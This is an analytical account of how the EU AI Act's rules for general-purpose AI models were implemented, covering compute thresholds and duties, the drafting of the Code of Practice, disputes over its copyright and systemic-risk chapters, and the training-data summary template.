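A company might train two models on the same 15 trillion tokens. The smaller, with 70 billion parameters, would take 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. The larger, with 400 billion parameters, would take 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than three times the threshold. The Act would therefore presume that only the larger one poses systemic risk. The table shows each model's duties, assuming that the Commission does not add the smaller model to the upper tier and the company does not successfully contest the larger one's status.

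| Duty | 70 billion, closed | 70 billion, open-source | 400 billion, closed | 400 billion, open-source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public training-data summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
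| Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The copyright duties are the same in all four cases, which is reasonable because the company copied the same works each time. The risk duties depend heavily on where the negotiators set the threshold. On computing alone, neither model would have crossed the threshold of 10²⁶ that Spain proposed in November 2023, but both would have crossed the 10²⁴ that Hacker wanted.

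Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on the company's design choices. The smaller model would cross it if the company trained it on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. At 15 trillion tokens, any model with more than about 111 billion parameters would cross it.

### The Code and the fines

Articles 53 and 55 do not specify how thorough a test must be or what a good copyright policy contains. Article 56 left such details to codes of practice, which companies would help write under the AI Office's supervision, with support from outside experts and other interested groups. The Commission can formally approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU.

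Following a code is voluntary. Providers can use one to demonstrate compliance until official technical standards exist. Providers that do not follow an approved code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. Article 53 attaches a presumption of compliance only to the standards, although Genna wrote that following a code creates one. A company that signed the code could therefore still be in breach of the Act, although it would know better what the AI Office expected.

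Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could face a fine of up to €3 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the fixed amount is higher, so a start-up with sales of €30 million could in theory be fined half that amount, though the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made in a code.

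The same maximum fine applies if a provider fails to publish a training-data summary, fails to test a dangerous model, or refuses to let the Commission examine its model. Article 55 does not include the requirement to hire outside testers that safety organisations had wanted, but the Commission can evaluate a model itself.

### What was left for later

European developers were fairly content. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) quotes Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, calling the Act "perfectly manageable for us" and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha calling it "fine". The developers had avoided risk duties on their smaller models, though Mensch still objected to disclosing business secrets.

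Later in February, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. This was awkward for politicians who had defended Mistral as an alternative to American companies. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. Corporate Europe Observatory presents the timing as suspicious, but offers no document showing that the two companies coordinated their lobbying on the Act.

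Rightsholders had won copyright duties for the developers of almost every model, whatever its size or licence, but no right to payment. The value of the training-data summary depended on a template that did not yet exist. According to XM's *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency*, Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said in mid-2024 that the published information had to be detailed enough for Scarlett Johansson or Beyoncé to know whether a developer had used their work. A list of datasets would reveal far less, and France's argument about trade secrets was sure to return.

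Safety organisations had secured binding duties and fines for the most capable models, but they depended on the Code more than rightsholders did. It is easy to notice when a company has not published a summary of its training data, but judging whether it has tested a model well enough requires detailed standards. The Act also did not specify how low a risk must be before a company may release a model, or who should check the company's judgement. Companies would help write the Code, so they would have a say in how these questions were answered.

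## Drafting the Code of Practice, September 2024 to March 2025

The AI Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the Code of Practice, three months before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. In September 2024 the Commission asked a group of independent experts to write the code (Kroet 2025, *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says*). Companies, rightsholders and safety organisations could only comment on the experts' drafts, and some had many more chances to do so than others.

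### Thirteen experts and four working groups

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including from any financial interest in the outcome. Three of them were Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also led the International AI Safety Report, in which 96 experts surveyed the evidence; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of Silicon Valley; and Alexander Peukert, a German professor of copyright law.

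Thirteen experts led four working groups. The first dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered only models with systemic risk and dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance respectively. This division followed the Act's two sets of duties. Nine of the experts worked on systemic risk. Two, Peukert and Céline Castets-Renard, signed the copyright section of the third draft.

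About a thousand people, including national officials and observers, took part in the working groups and workshops. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the chairs published a draft, collected written comments, held a meeting of each working group and then wrote the next draft. They also met model providers in dedicated workshops and presented their work to the member states and Parliament. The first draft drew 354 written submissions.

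The timetable was tight. The first draft appeared on 14 November, with comments due two weeks later. The second appeared on 19 December, with comments due on 15 January, and the working group discussed that draft's copyright section on 17 January. The third draft, due in mid-February, appeared on 11 March, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

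### Contact and bargaining

Participants commented on their own working groups' parts of the draft. Communia, an open-culture group, was in the first working group, according to its *2nd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). A writers' federation in that group and a safety organisation in the third would therefore have attended different meetings and commented on different parts of the draft, unless one of them had the staff to follow both groups.

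Finding allies was hard even within a single group. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants but did not get one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen during meetings and looked them up afterwards. "You want to find allies," she said, but "if you don't know who is part of the group, you cannot coordinate." Nothing in her account suggests that she was looking for safety organisations in particular. The division into groups probably made contact between the two camps less likely, but they could still have met outside the process, as they could have during the trilogues.

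It affected bargaining more. Model providers, national governments and the AI Office had an interest in every part of the Code. A company could concede on safety tests and hold firm on training data, or the reverse. Rightsholders could not trade concessions on safety for a better copyright section, because they had no say over the safety chapters. Safety organisations likewise had no say over copyright.

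The companies could also refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Since the Code was voluntary, a strict text that the largest developers rejected would have had limited use. One civil society participant thought the drafters wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". If so, the drafters were mainly trading strict rules for signatures, and they could have made concessions on copyright, safety or both.

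### The study of who had access

Pfister Fetz's account comes from *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German organisation LobbyControl. The groups interviewed participants, many anonymously, and obtained lobbying papers that companies had sent to national governments.

According to the study, nearly 400 organisations were approved to take part. A little over 30 of these seem to have been invited to the provider workshops, since the study describes the 15 American companies on the list as nearly half the total. At the workshops, the companies could speak directly with the chairs. Everyone else attended large online meetings and submitted questions in advance through a polling tool. Participants voted on the questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular, although sources said it sometimes avoided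 controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, but they could react to other speakers with emojis.

The Commission's announcements confirm that the provider workshops took place. In December the Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants, but the study's sources said the minutes never arrived. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) mentions plans for extra workshops with civil society and with companies that build on the models. By then the chairs had written three of the four planned drafts. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom-of-expression group, said that at civil society's only workshop, the chairs said they could now make only minor changes.

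The study also looked at three contractors that helped the AI Office run the process: the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera, and the think tank CEPS. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, and CEPS had the largest technology companies as paying members. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers. Sources said the contractors collected questions and summarised written comments. This would have given them a chance to distort the comments, but the study gives no example of this. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

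The Commission and the AI Office had not replied to the investigators by publication. Wavestone cited its clients' privacy and would not say what it had done for the AI Office, and the other two contractors did not respond. The study reports no reply from Google or Microsoft to its findings, but it quotes Google's January complaint to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the number of organisations, but that number is weak evidence of who could talk to the chairs.

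The evidence for unequal access is good, but it is harder to show that the workshops changed the text. The study compares companies' requests with later drafts and finds several matches, but it takes those requests from papers sent to governments, so the companies may have influenced the drafts through governments instead. The chairs may also have found some of the companies' arguments convincing. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain was less critical of the process. He pointed out that the Act had not required the Commission to include civil society, and said the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise".

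### Copyright in the three drafts

Rightsholders began with high expectations. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Creators and rightholders organisations call for a meaningful implementation* (2024), a letter from 24 organisations, appeared two weeks before the first draft and asked for rules that would produce a "healthy and sustainable licensing market". In December, 13 organisations of creative workers, from translators to voice actors, went further in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on Europe’s creative communities* (2024). They wanted consent and payment, and doubted that the text-and-data-mining exception covered generative AI. They answered the developers' argument about trade secrets by saying that a recipe "may remain secret but that does not justify stealing the ingredients".

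The Code could set how much care a developer had to take with other people's works, but it could not create a right to payment, because the Act contained none. The table compares four measures in Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), and Peukert and Castets-Renard's copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

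| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Reasonable copyright checks before signing a contract | Reasonable efforts to get assurances and test whether they are plausible; otherwise, assess random samples | Reasonable efforts to find out whether the data's collector obeyed robots.txt |
| Pirate sites | Reasonable measures to exclude pirated sources, for example those on a Commission watch list | Reasonable measures to exclude widely known pirate sites | Reasonable efforts to exclude sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as pirate |
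| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt; best efforts to respect other suitable signals | The same, with efforts in proportion to the company's size | Obey robots.txt; best efforts to respect other signals that are industry standards or widely adopted and generally agreed |
| Complaints | Companies encouraged to accept them | Companies must accept complaints about the use of specific works; small firms exempt | Companies must accept complaints about breaches of the Code's copyright section |

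The second draft was weaker than the first in some places and stronger in others. The first required developers to "ensure" that they had lawful access to the works they mined, while the second required only "reasonable and proportionate efforts". On 27 January, publishers, producers and collecting societies protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Their legal argument was strong, because the exception applies only when access is lawful, however hard a company has tried to ensure it. Officials involved in the drafting told Kroet that the rules had to be abstract because they covered many sectors, from music to text. That explains why the Code could not name a file format for every industry, but it does not explain why the drafters lowered the standard.

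The second draft, however, required more for datasets from third parties. A developer that bought an archive of news articles from a data broker, for example, would have had to ask whether the broker had lawful access to the articles and respected opt-outs, and then consider whether the answer was believable. For a free public dataset with no assurances, the developer would have had to make reasonable efforts to examine a random sample.

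Google and Microsoft opposed these measures, complaining in their papers that they would have to "demonstrate proof of compliance" and that the measures would "reverse the burden of proof". BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. The third draft dropped the sampling and kept only one question for the broker, which was whether the crawler that collected the articles had obeyed robots.txt. The answer would not show whether the broker had respected an opt-out stated in a newspaper's terms and conditions.

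The third draft also left a gap in its rules on piracy. Court documents had revealed in January that Meta trained models on LibGen, a large library of pirated books. The draft's rule on pirate sites applied only to web crawling. A developer that obtained the books another way, such as by downloading a ready-made copy of the library, came under the rule on third-party data, which covered robots.txt but not piracy. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which noted that at least two of its own books were in LibGen, cited an analysis by Open Future that reached the same conclusion. Copying the pirated books could still be illegal, but a company could have done it without breaking this part of the Code.

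Rightsholders won a few points. A complaints procedure, which the first draft only encouraged, became a commitment. The third draft also dropped the exemptions for small firms, which rightsholders had criticised in January and February. But the procedure now covered only breaches of a company's commitments under the Code, so a novelist could not use it to complain that a company had used her book without permission.

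Rightsholders wanted the Code to treat robots.txt as one tool among several, but they lost this argument in every draft. An illustrator cannot control the robots.txt file on every site that reposts her pictures, so a rights reservation stored in the image file itself would serve her better. The third draft mentioned such metadata, but it required companies only to make best efforts to respect it, and only once it was an industry standard or widely adopted and generally agreed.

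Some critics overstated their case. The third draft kept the ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model in companies' terms of use, except for open-source models, but Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the ban had become mere "reasonable efforts". That softer wording applied to a different measure, meant to stop models from memorising and repeating protected works.

### Systemic risk in the three drafts

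The chairs of the three groups on systemic risk explained many of their changes in boxes beside the text of the second draft. They often described who had asked for what, but referred only to "providers" and "other stakeholders" without naming any of them. The copyright section had no such boxes, so requests on safety are easier to trace than requests on copyright.

The first draft named six risks that companies had to assess:

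- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over autonomous models;
- the automation of AI research;
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

The second draft made the automation of research part of a broader risk, the loss of human oversight, which left five compulsory risks. It also added a second list of risks that companies only had to consider when looking for further dangers. That list included accidents, privacy violations, illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, democracy or the environment. The chairs said they wanted to mark clearly which risks formed the immediate basis for assessment, while leaving room for others. They did not say whether anyone had asked for the split.

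Fundamental-rights groups objected that it made their main concerns optional. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional list as well. Corporate Europe Observatory took the shared wording as proof that the two rivals had coordinated. They may instead have copied a trade association's text, but that would also have been joint lobbying. The third draft made the change they wanted, and developers now had to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to a model's high-impact capabilities. Van der Geest pointed out that developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

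The dangers that most concerned safety organisations, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, stayed on the compulsory list in all three drafts. Industry's success in shaping the list therefore came mainly at the expense of groups working on discrimination and other fundamental rights.

Safety organisations did less well on outside testing. The first draft committed companies to "sufficient independent expert testing" before they released a model. Under the second, a company did not need outside assessors for a given risk if it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market and it had the expertise to do the assessment itself. A company that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could also rely on its own staff.

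According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, some participants wanted stricter rules on outside testing and others wanted no obligation at all. Providers said that there were few qualified assessors, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could turn into a system of approval before release. The chairs answered the last concern by clarifying that the safety report was due only at release and that a company could reject an assessor's recommendations. The objection about qualified assessors was reasonable, and Microsoft had been making it since 2023. But an exception for companies that find no assessor weakens their incentive to help create more of them. The dispute over outside testing continued until the final safety chapter.

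After comments from unnamed participants, the chairs also dropped the first draft's requirement that a company send the AI Office the same safety report it had used for its own decision. The participants argued that the requirement might lead company lawyers to insist on approving research into a model's dangers before it began. That is plausible, but dropping the requirement also made it easier for a company to show the regulator a more reassuring document than the one its managers had read.

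An anonymous representative of a non-profit working on AI governance told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk measures, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The copyright dispute may therefore have drawn some industry pressure away from the safety chapters. But the comparison is one participant's impression, and no document shows that the drafters gave way on copyright to keep a safety rule.

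### Artists as a "systemic risk"

On 17 February 2025, between the second and third drafts, 15 organisations of authors and performers wrote to Virkkunen and to Glenn Micallef, the commissioner for culture. Their *Joint letter to Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Micallef* (Society of Audiovisual Authors, 2025) mostly repeated complaints about lawful access, pirate sites and robots.txt. Near the end, the organisations claimed that AI's impact on the people they represented "constitutes a systemic risk".

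This wording was striking in a letter about a Code with a compulsory list of systemic risks. The organisations used the claim to argue for a more responsible AI industry and fair payment, but they did not cite the Act's definition of systemic risk or ask the chairs to add creative workers to the list.

Under Article 3(65) of the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities that define the upper tier of models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or the harm they may do, and be able to spread at scale through the products built on them.

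The creators could make a good case on impact and scale. Widely used models that translate, illustrate and imitate voices could affect several cultural markets at once, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects intellectual property. Thousands of products can also use the same model, and each might replace some paid work.

The requirement about high-impact capabilities is a much bigger problem for the creators. Copying a book without permission is something a developer does during training, not a capability of the finished model. Illustrators can also lose commissions to an image generator far below the computing threshold. The creators would have had a stronger case if they had limited it to work that only the most advanced models do well, such as translating a whole novel to a publishable standard. A company might then have had to assess the loss of that work, but not the unlicensed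 copying that took up most of the letter.

The second draft also suggested practical tests for identifying systemic risks, including whether the harm is irreversible, whether a developer can assess it, and whether major international reports recognise it. Harm to translators, for example, may be irreversible, since those who leave the profession may never return, but a developer can't easily measure how many have left because of its model.

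The creators had better support on international recognition than they seem to have realised. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, lists copyright infringement and effects on the labour market among that report's "systemic risks". The report used the term for risks from the widespread use of AI, a broader definition than the Act's. Three of the Code's thirteen experts, including Bengio, helped write the report. The creators' claim therefore made sense as AI safety research used the term, though it fitted the Act poorly.

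Success would have brought them limited benefits, because only providers of the most capable models would have had to assess the risk, and they could have reduced it without paying anyone. The wording is not evidence of an alliance either. No safety organisation signed the letter. EGAIR, whose leaders had spoken to the safety advocate Remmelt Ellen in 2023, had signed the creators' December letter but did not sign this one. The third draft then shortened the compulsory list instead of extending it.

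### Two protests in one week

In late March, two groups objected to the third draft within days of each other. Meyer (2025) reported on both in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan*.

The first protest was a letter to Virkkunen from eight people who had negotiated the AI Act. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs; Carme Artigas, who had represented the Council during the Spanish presidency; and Axel Voss. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary, and said this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement. They argued that the drafters had confused how a model is classified with which risks its provider must assess. In their view, a model's capabilities help decide whether it belongs in the upper tier, but the provider of an upper-tier model must assess all the systemic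 risks it poses, including any that don't come from those capabilities.

The negotiators knew best what they had meant, and recital 110 of the Act supports them by mentioning democratic processes, harmful bias and discrimination. But the definition they had agreed on says a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, so Google and Microsoft could defend a narrower list of risks from the Act's text.

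The second protest came on 28 March from a coalition that included film producers, book publishers, record companies and journalists. In the *Joint statement on the third draft*, published by STM, an association of academic publishers, they said the drafters had largely ignored their comments. They objected to the "reasonable efforts" standard, the weaker checks on third-party datasets, the short list of pirate sites and the continued preference for robots.txt. They concluded: "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft."

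They exaggerated one point in their statement by saying that the draft had entirely removed the requirement for companies to be open about how they respect opt-outs. Peukert and Castets-Renard had kept a commitment to take reasonable measures to let rightsholders obtain this information. The second draft had required companies to publish it, so the change was still a loss for rightsholders.

There is no sign that the two groups planned their protests together. The negotiators' letter does not mention copyright, although Voss was one of the creators' best-known supporters in Parliament. The rightsholders' statement does not mention systemic risk, although authors' and performers' organisations had used the term six weeks earlier. Both groups complained that the Code contradicted the Act, and Meyer described the second protest as adding to the pressure on the Commission.

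The negotiators' concerns also differed somewhat from those of the safety organisations. Their letter concentrated on elections, discrimination and freedom of information. They did not need to defend the rules on weapons or loss of control, because the third draft had kept them.

The negotiators also asked Virkkunen to reject a text that did not respect the Act, so both groups were prepared to lose the whole Code. This made sense for rightsholders, because without a Code they would still have had copyright law and the courts, and developers could not have cited a weak official standard in their defence. Safety organisations depended more on the Code, and without it would have had only the general duties in Article 55. The Commission could have written common rules itself, though it was under pressure from the same companies and had promised them that the Code would bring no "extra burden".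 If it had followed the rightsholders' advice, the safety chapters would have been lost along with the copyright section.

In reply, the Commission told both groups that the Code was a compromise and that it would look at the final draft before deciding whether to approve it.

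## The final copyright chapter and the training-data template

The Code of Practice was due by 2 May 2025, but the AI Office did not publish it until 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply. The template for the training-data summary followed on 24 July. Rightsholders spent the spring trying to change both texts.

### The missed deadline

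The AI Office said it was postponing the Code to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders", according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. By then few people were happy with the third draft. Several governments, including Spain's, wanted a comprehensive revision. In late April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission that the draft had "flaws" and contained several elements "not found in the AI Act". Haeck (2025) pointed out in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* that many of the Mission's complaints matched those of American technology companies.

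Boniface de Champris of CCIA, whose members include the largest of those companies, told Haeck that months had been "lost to debates that went beyond the AI Act's agreed scope". He also mentioned a proposal that EU legislators had explicitly rejected. He did not name the proposal in the remarks Haeck quotes, so he may have meant copyright or the safety chapters.

The law firm Slaughter and May attributed the delay partly to the difficulty of satisfying both AI developers and the creative industries on the copyright rules. In June the AI Office was talking separately to model providers to secure their support, and had not disclosed the copyright measures or the template. STM, which represents academic publishers, expected in *EU AI Act's Code of Practice and summary of training content* that these two texts might significantly influence which companies signed. STM had reason to stress copyright,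 but Slaughter and May had less of a stake. Copyright was probably an important cause of the delay, but nobody has shown that it was the main one. The American objections and the dispute over discrimination would have caused trouble without it.

The longer the Code was delayed, the easier it became for opponents of the Act to argue for postponing all its legal duties, including the frontier-risk provisions. Google, Meta, Mistral, the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML and several governments called for the EU to postpone the Act, partly because companies still had no Code to follow. On 3 July, a Commission spokesperson said the Code was expected to take effect only at the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025). The legal duties were still due to apply from August.

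### Letters and petitions

In March the rightsholders' coalition had declared that no Code would be better than the third draft. It then made a more constructive offer in a letter from 37 organisations to the member states' ambassadors, published as CEPIC's *EU AI Act*. They suggested temporarily removing the copyright section so that the rest of the Code would not be late, and continuing talks on copyright afterwards. They worried most that courts might use the Code to interpret copyright law, which would let its signatories decide for themselves what compliance meant.

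This was the closest the rightsholders came to protecting the safety chapters, because the plan would have separated those chapters from the copyright dispute. But the organisations did not mention safety, and the plan would also have rid them of a text they disliked. The Commission kept the copyright section in the Code.

The organisations also asked for a separate consultation on the draft template. They argued that companies were using "unfounded claims of trade secrets" to avoid giving basic information about the works they had used.

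Meanwhile, a German initiative called Creators for Europe United collected 10,000 signatures for an open letter to Virkkunen at the Commission. According to Publishers Weekly, the signatories demanded payment, enforcement of copyright law, a say in AI governance and full transparency about every work used in training. The Commission could have used the template to meet much of the demand for transparency, but neither the template nor the Code could create a right to payment.

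On 20 May creators and media executives took their case to the European Parliament, at an event called "Stay True to the Act, Stay True to Culture". Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and Anne-Sylvie Bameule of the French publisher Actes Sud both spoke. Bameule said the Commission's "fake AI transparency" would allow AI companies to keep stealing millions of books.

One of the hosts was Brando Benifei, who had signed the negotiators' letter in March against making some risk assessments voluntary. He told Haeck that the Code must not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy". Rightsholders and defenders of the risk rules therefore shared an ally, but this does not mean they coordinated their campaigns. As one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act, Benifei had his own reason to defend all of it.

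### The final copyright measures

The final chapter has five measures, one fewer than the third draft. Slaughter and May found that many of the changes favoured rightsholders. The main exception was the deletion of the rule on datasets from third parties.

A signatory must describe its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make somebody responsible for it. These requirements hardly changed. Publishing a summary of the policy remained optional, a concession developers had already won in the third draft. Rightsholders did better in the surrounding text, which now states that following the Code "does not constitute compliance" with copyright law, and that a company must check the relevant national law before copying anything. If a developer cites the Code in court, the other side can cite this disclaimer in response.

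The rules on lawful access also moved in the rightsholders' favour. The third draft and the final text both forbid crawlers to get around paywalls, but the draft required only "reasonable efforts" to exclude pirate sites, while the final text requires companies to exclude them. Peukert and Castets-Renard had also limited their draft rule to sites with "no substantial legitimate uses", a condition that the final version lacks. The rule still covers only sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers at the time of crawling, so it may not cover a pirate library that has just moved to a new address.

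The final copyright chapter dropped a measure that committed companies to asking how third parties had collected the data they supplied. Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) recounts that the working group's chair had told participants that every category of stakeholder criticized the measure. Rightsholders had found it too weak and developers had found it too burdensome, but dropping it helped only the developers. Like the third draft, the final chapter also does not cover ready-made collections of pirated books.

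Both the third draft and the final text require companies to obey robots.txt. The third draft required only "best efforts" to respect other opt-out signals, such as a reservation stored in an image file. The final text makes this a full commitment, as both Communia and the rightsholders had wanted. But a signal counts only if a standards body has adopted it, or if it is technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed in talks organised at EU level. An illustrator who adds a reservation to her image files today therefore gains little until that type of signal meets one of these two conditions.

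Companies must also publish which crawlers they use and how those crawlers treat opt-outs, and notify rightsholders automatically when this information changes. A newspaper can use it to block a crawler or look for its visits in the server logs. Communia complained that the final version had dropped all commitments to disclose information publicly. This is right about the copyright policy but seems wrong about crawlers, since the third draft mentioned publication only as an example of how a company might inform rightsholders.

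Both the third draft and the final text recommend that companies that also run a search engine try to ensure that a website that opts out of AI training doesn't suffer in the search results. The third draft referred to "findability" in general, while the final text covers only direct effects on indexing, a small change that favoured the search companies.

The rule on infringing outputs went through several versions. Early drafts could have required filters that compare a chatbot's answers with protected works. Communia opposed such filters because they might block lawful quotation or parody. The third draft called for reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising works to the point that it repeatedly reproduced them. The chair then had doubts about "memorisation", a technical term with no legal definition.

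The final text instead requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce training content in an infringing way. This is better for rightsholders, because a songwriter no longer has to show that a model reproduces her lyrics repeatedly. The text lets companies choose the safeguards, so filters could return. Companies must still ban infringing uses in their terms and conditions. Providers of open-source models, whom the third draft had exempted, must now warn users against such uses in the documentation.

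Finally, a signatory must name a contact for rightsholders and accept their complaints. The third draft did not expressly require signatories to act on complaints. The final chapter requires them to handle each complaint carefully and without undue delay, though they may disregard one that is clearly baseless or that repeats an earlier complaint by the same person which they have already answered. This was another gain for rightsholders, although they can complain only about breaches of the Code.

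### What the template requires

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every provider of a general-purpose model must fill in the template, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duty covers new models from 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve.

In 2024 France's culture minister set up a task force to clarify what the summary had to contain and to propose a template. Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal presented their proposal that December in *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation* (2024). The proposal was more demanding than the template the European Commission adopted in July 2025. The table compares it with the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

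| | Commission's template | French advisers' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; general description of the others | Documentation of the datasets, with unique identifiers where available; less detail for works in the public domain or under free licences |
| Licensed works | Whether the company has licences, and for which types of content | Whether commercial or partnership agreements exist |
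| Other private datasets | Names only if already publicly known; otherwise a general description | How the data was collected and on what legal basis |
| Scraped websites | Crawler names, dates of collection, a description and the top 10% of domains | The address of each page and the date of collection |
| Opt-outs | The measures taken and the signals respected | The signals respected, and any checks on data from third parties |

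A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type that the company used. A developer that trains on ten trillion tokens of text from public datasets must therefore name any dataset of more than 300 billion tokens. It would only have to describe a collection of 200 billion tokens in general terms, even though such a collection could contain two million novels of 100,000 tokens each.

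The template requires most companies to list the top 10% of the domains they crawled themselves, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* reports that FineWeb, a large public dataset of web pages, covers about four million domains. The 1,000 domains with the most pages account for 13% of the total, and the top 10,000 for 28%. A large developer that crawled the same four million domains would have to list 400,000 of them, while a small firm would have to list only 1,000, leaving most of its pages unaccounted for. The comparison is rough because the template ranks domains by the size of their content, while the FineWeb figures count pages. The lighter rule spares start-ups some paperwork, but copying affects a publisher in the same way whatever the size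 of the developer.

If either company downloaded FineWeb, it would have to name only the dataset, not the domains in it. Naming the dataset would be more useful to a publisher, which could search FineWeb for its own articles. The template therefore reveals much more about data anyone could already inspect than about data a company has gathered itself.

### A songwriter and a small publisher

A songwriter could learn from a summary whether the company had trained the model on audio, and whether the total was under 10,000 hours, between 10,000 and a million hours, or more. She could see whether the company had licensed any audio, but not from whom. She might find a video platform or a lyrics site among the top domains, but the template requires only domain names such as "example.com", so she would not know whether one of her songs was among the millions on the site.

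An earlier draft of the template would have required a list of the top 10% of domains for each type of data, according to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*. The final version allows a single list, as long as it is representative of all types, so it may reveal a little less.

A small publisher with its own website would be in a better position, at least if a large company had crawled it. In the FineWeb example, the publisher's site would only have to rank among the first 400,000 to be listed. The publisher would still not know which articles the company had used. If the site was not listed, the publisher could ask the company. The Commission recommends that companies answer such requests in good faith but does not require them to.

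Bensamoun and colleagues wanted to spare rightsholders this guessing. They found that when a rightsholder suspected a company of using its works, the company would ask it to name the works and where they came from, which the rightsholder often could not know. A list of page addresses would solve much of this problem. They thought it did not matter if the list ran to billions of lines, because AI companies routinely handle that much data. They accepted that some listed pages might never have reached the model, since developers filter their data, but a company could then prove that those pages had not been used.

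They would have let companies keep their methods for filtering and preparing content as trade secrets, but not the content itself. They also argued that information must actually be secret to qualify, which is difficult to claim for a public archive such as Common Crawl. This argument is strong for public datasets but weaker for a company's own crawl, because a rival could learn a lot from knowing which pages the company had chosen.

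The Commission answered that details of specific works would go beyond a "summary". The French advisers thought the word meant only that companies could omit technical information. That reading is strained, because Recital 107 gives a list of the main datasets as its example of a suitable summary, and nobody would normally call a list of billions of addresses a summary. But the Commission could have gone further within the law, for instance by requiring companies to answer a publisher that asks about its own website.

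### Four verdicts on the package

On 30 July 2025, 40 organisations rejected the Code, the template and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. In IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), they called the result "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" and said the Commission was selling out creative industries that contributed nearly 7% of EU GDP. They asked the Commission to revisit the whole package, and Parliament and the member states to challenge the process.

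The organisations were right that the template would not tell most creators whether a company had used their work. Their criticism of the Code was less fair, because they did not acknowledge any of the commitments that had become stricter since March. They also criticised the Code as a whole without discussing its safety chapter, although in the spring they had proposed letting the rest of the Code go ahead.

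Rachida Dati, France's culture minister, replied on 4 August. In the French Ministry of Culture's *Regulation on artificial intelligence* (2025), she claimed that the Code "fully incorporates French positions on copyright". As examples, she said that the Code does not replace copyright law and that it prohibits any training on pirate sites. The first point is correct, but she exaggerated the second, because the ban covers only crawling, and only sites that the authorities have already recognised as pirate.

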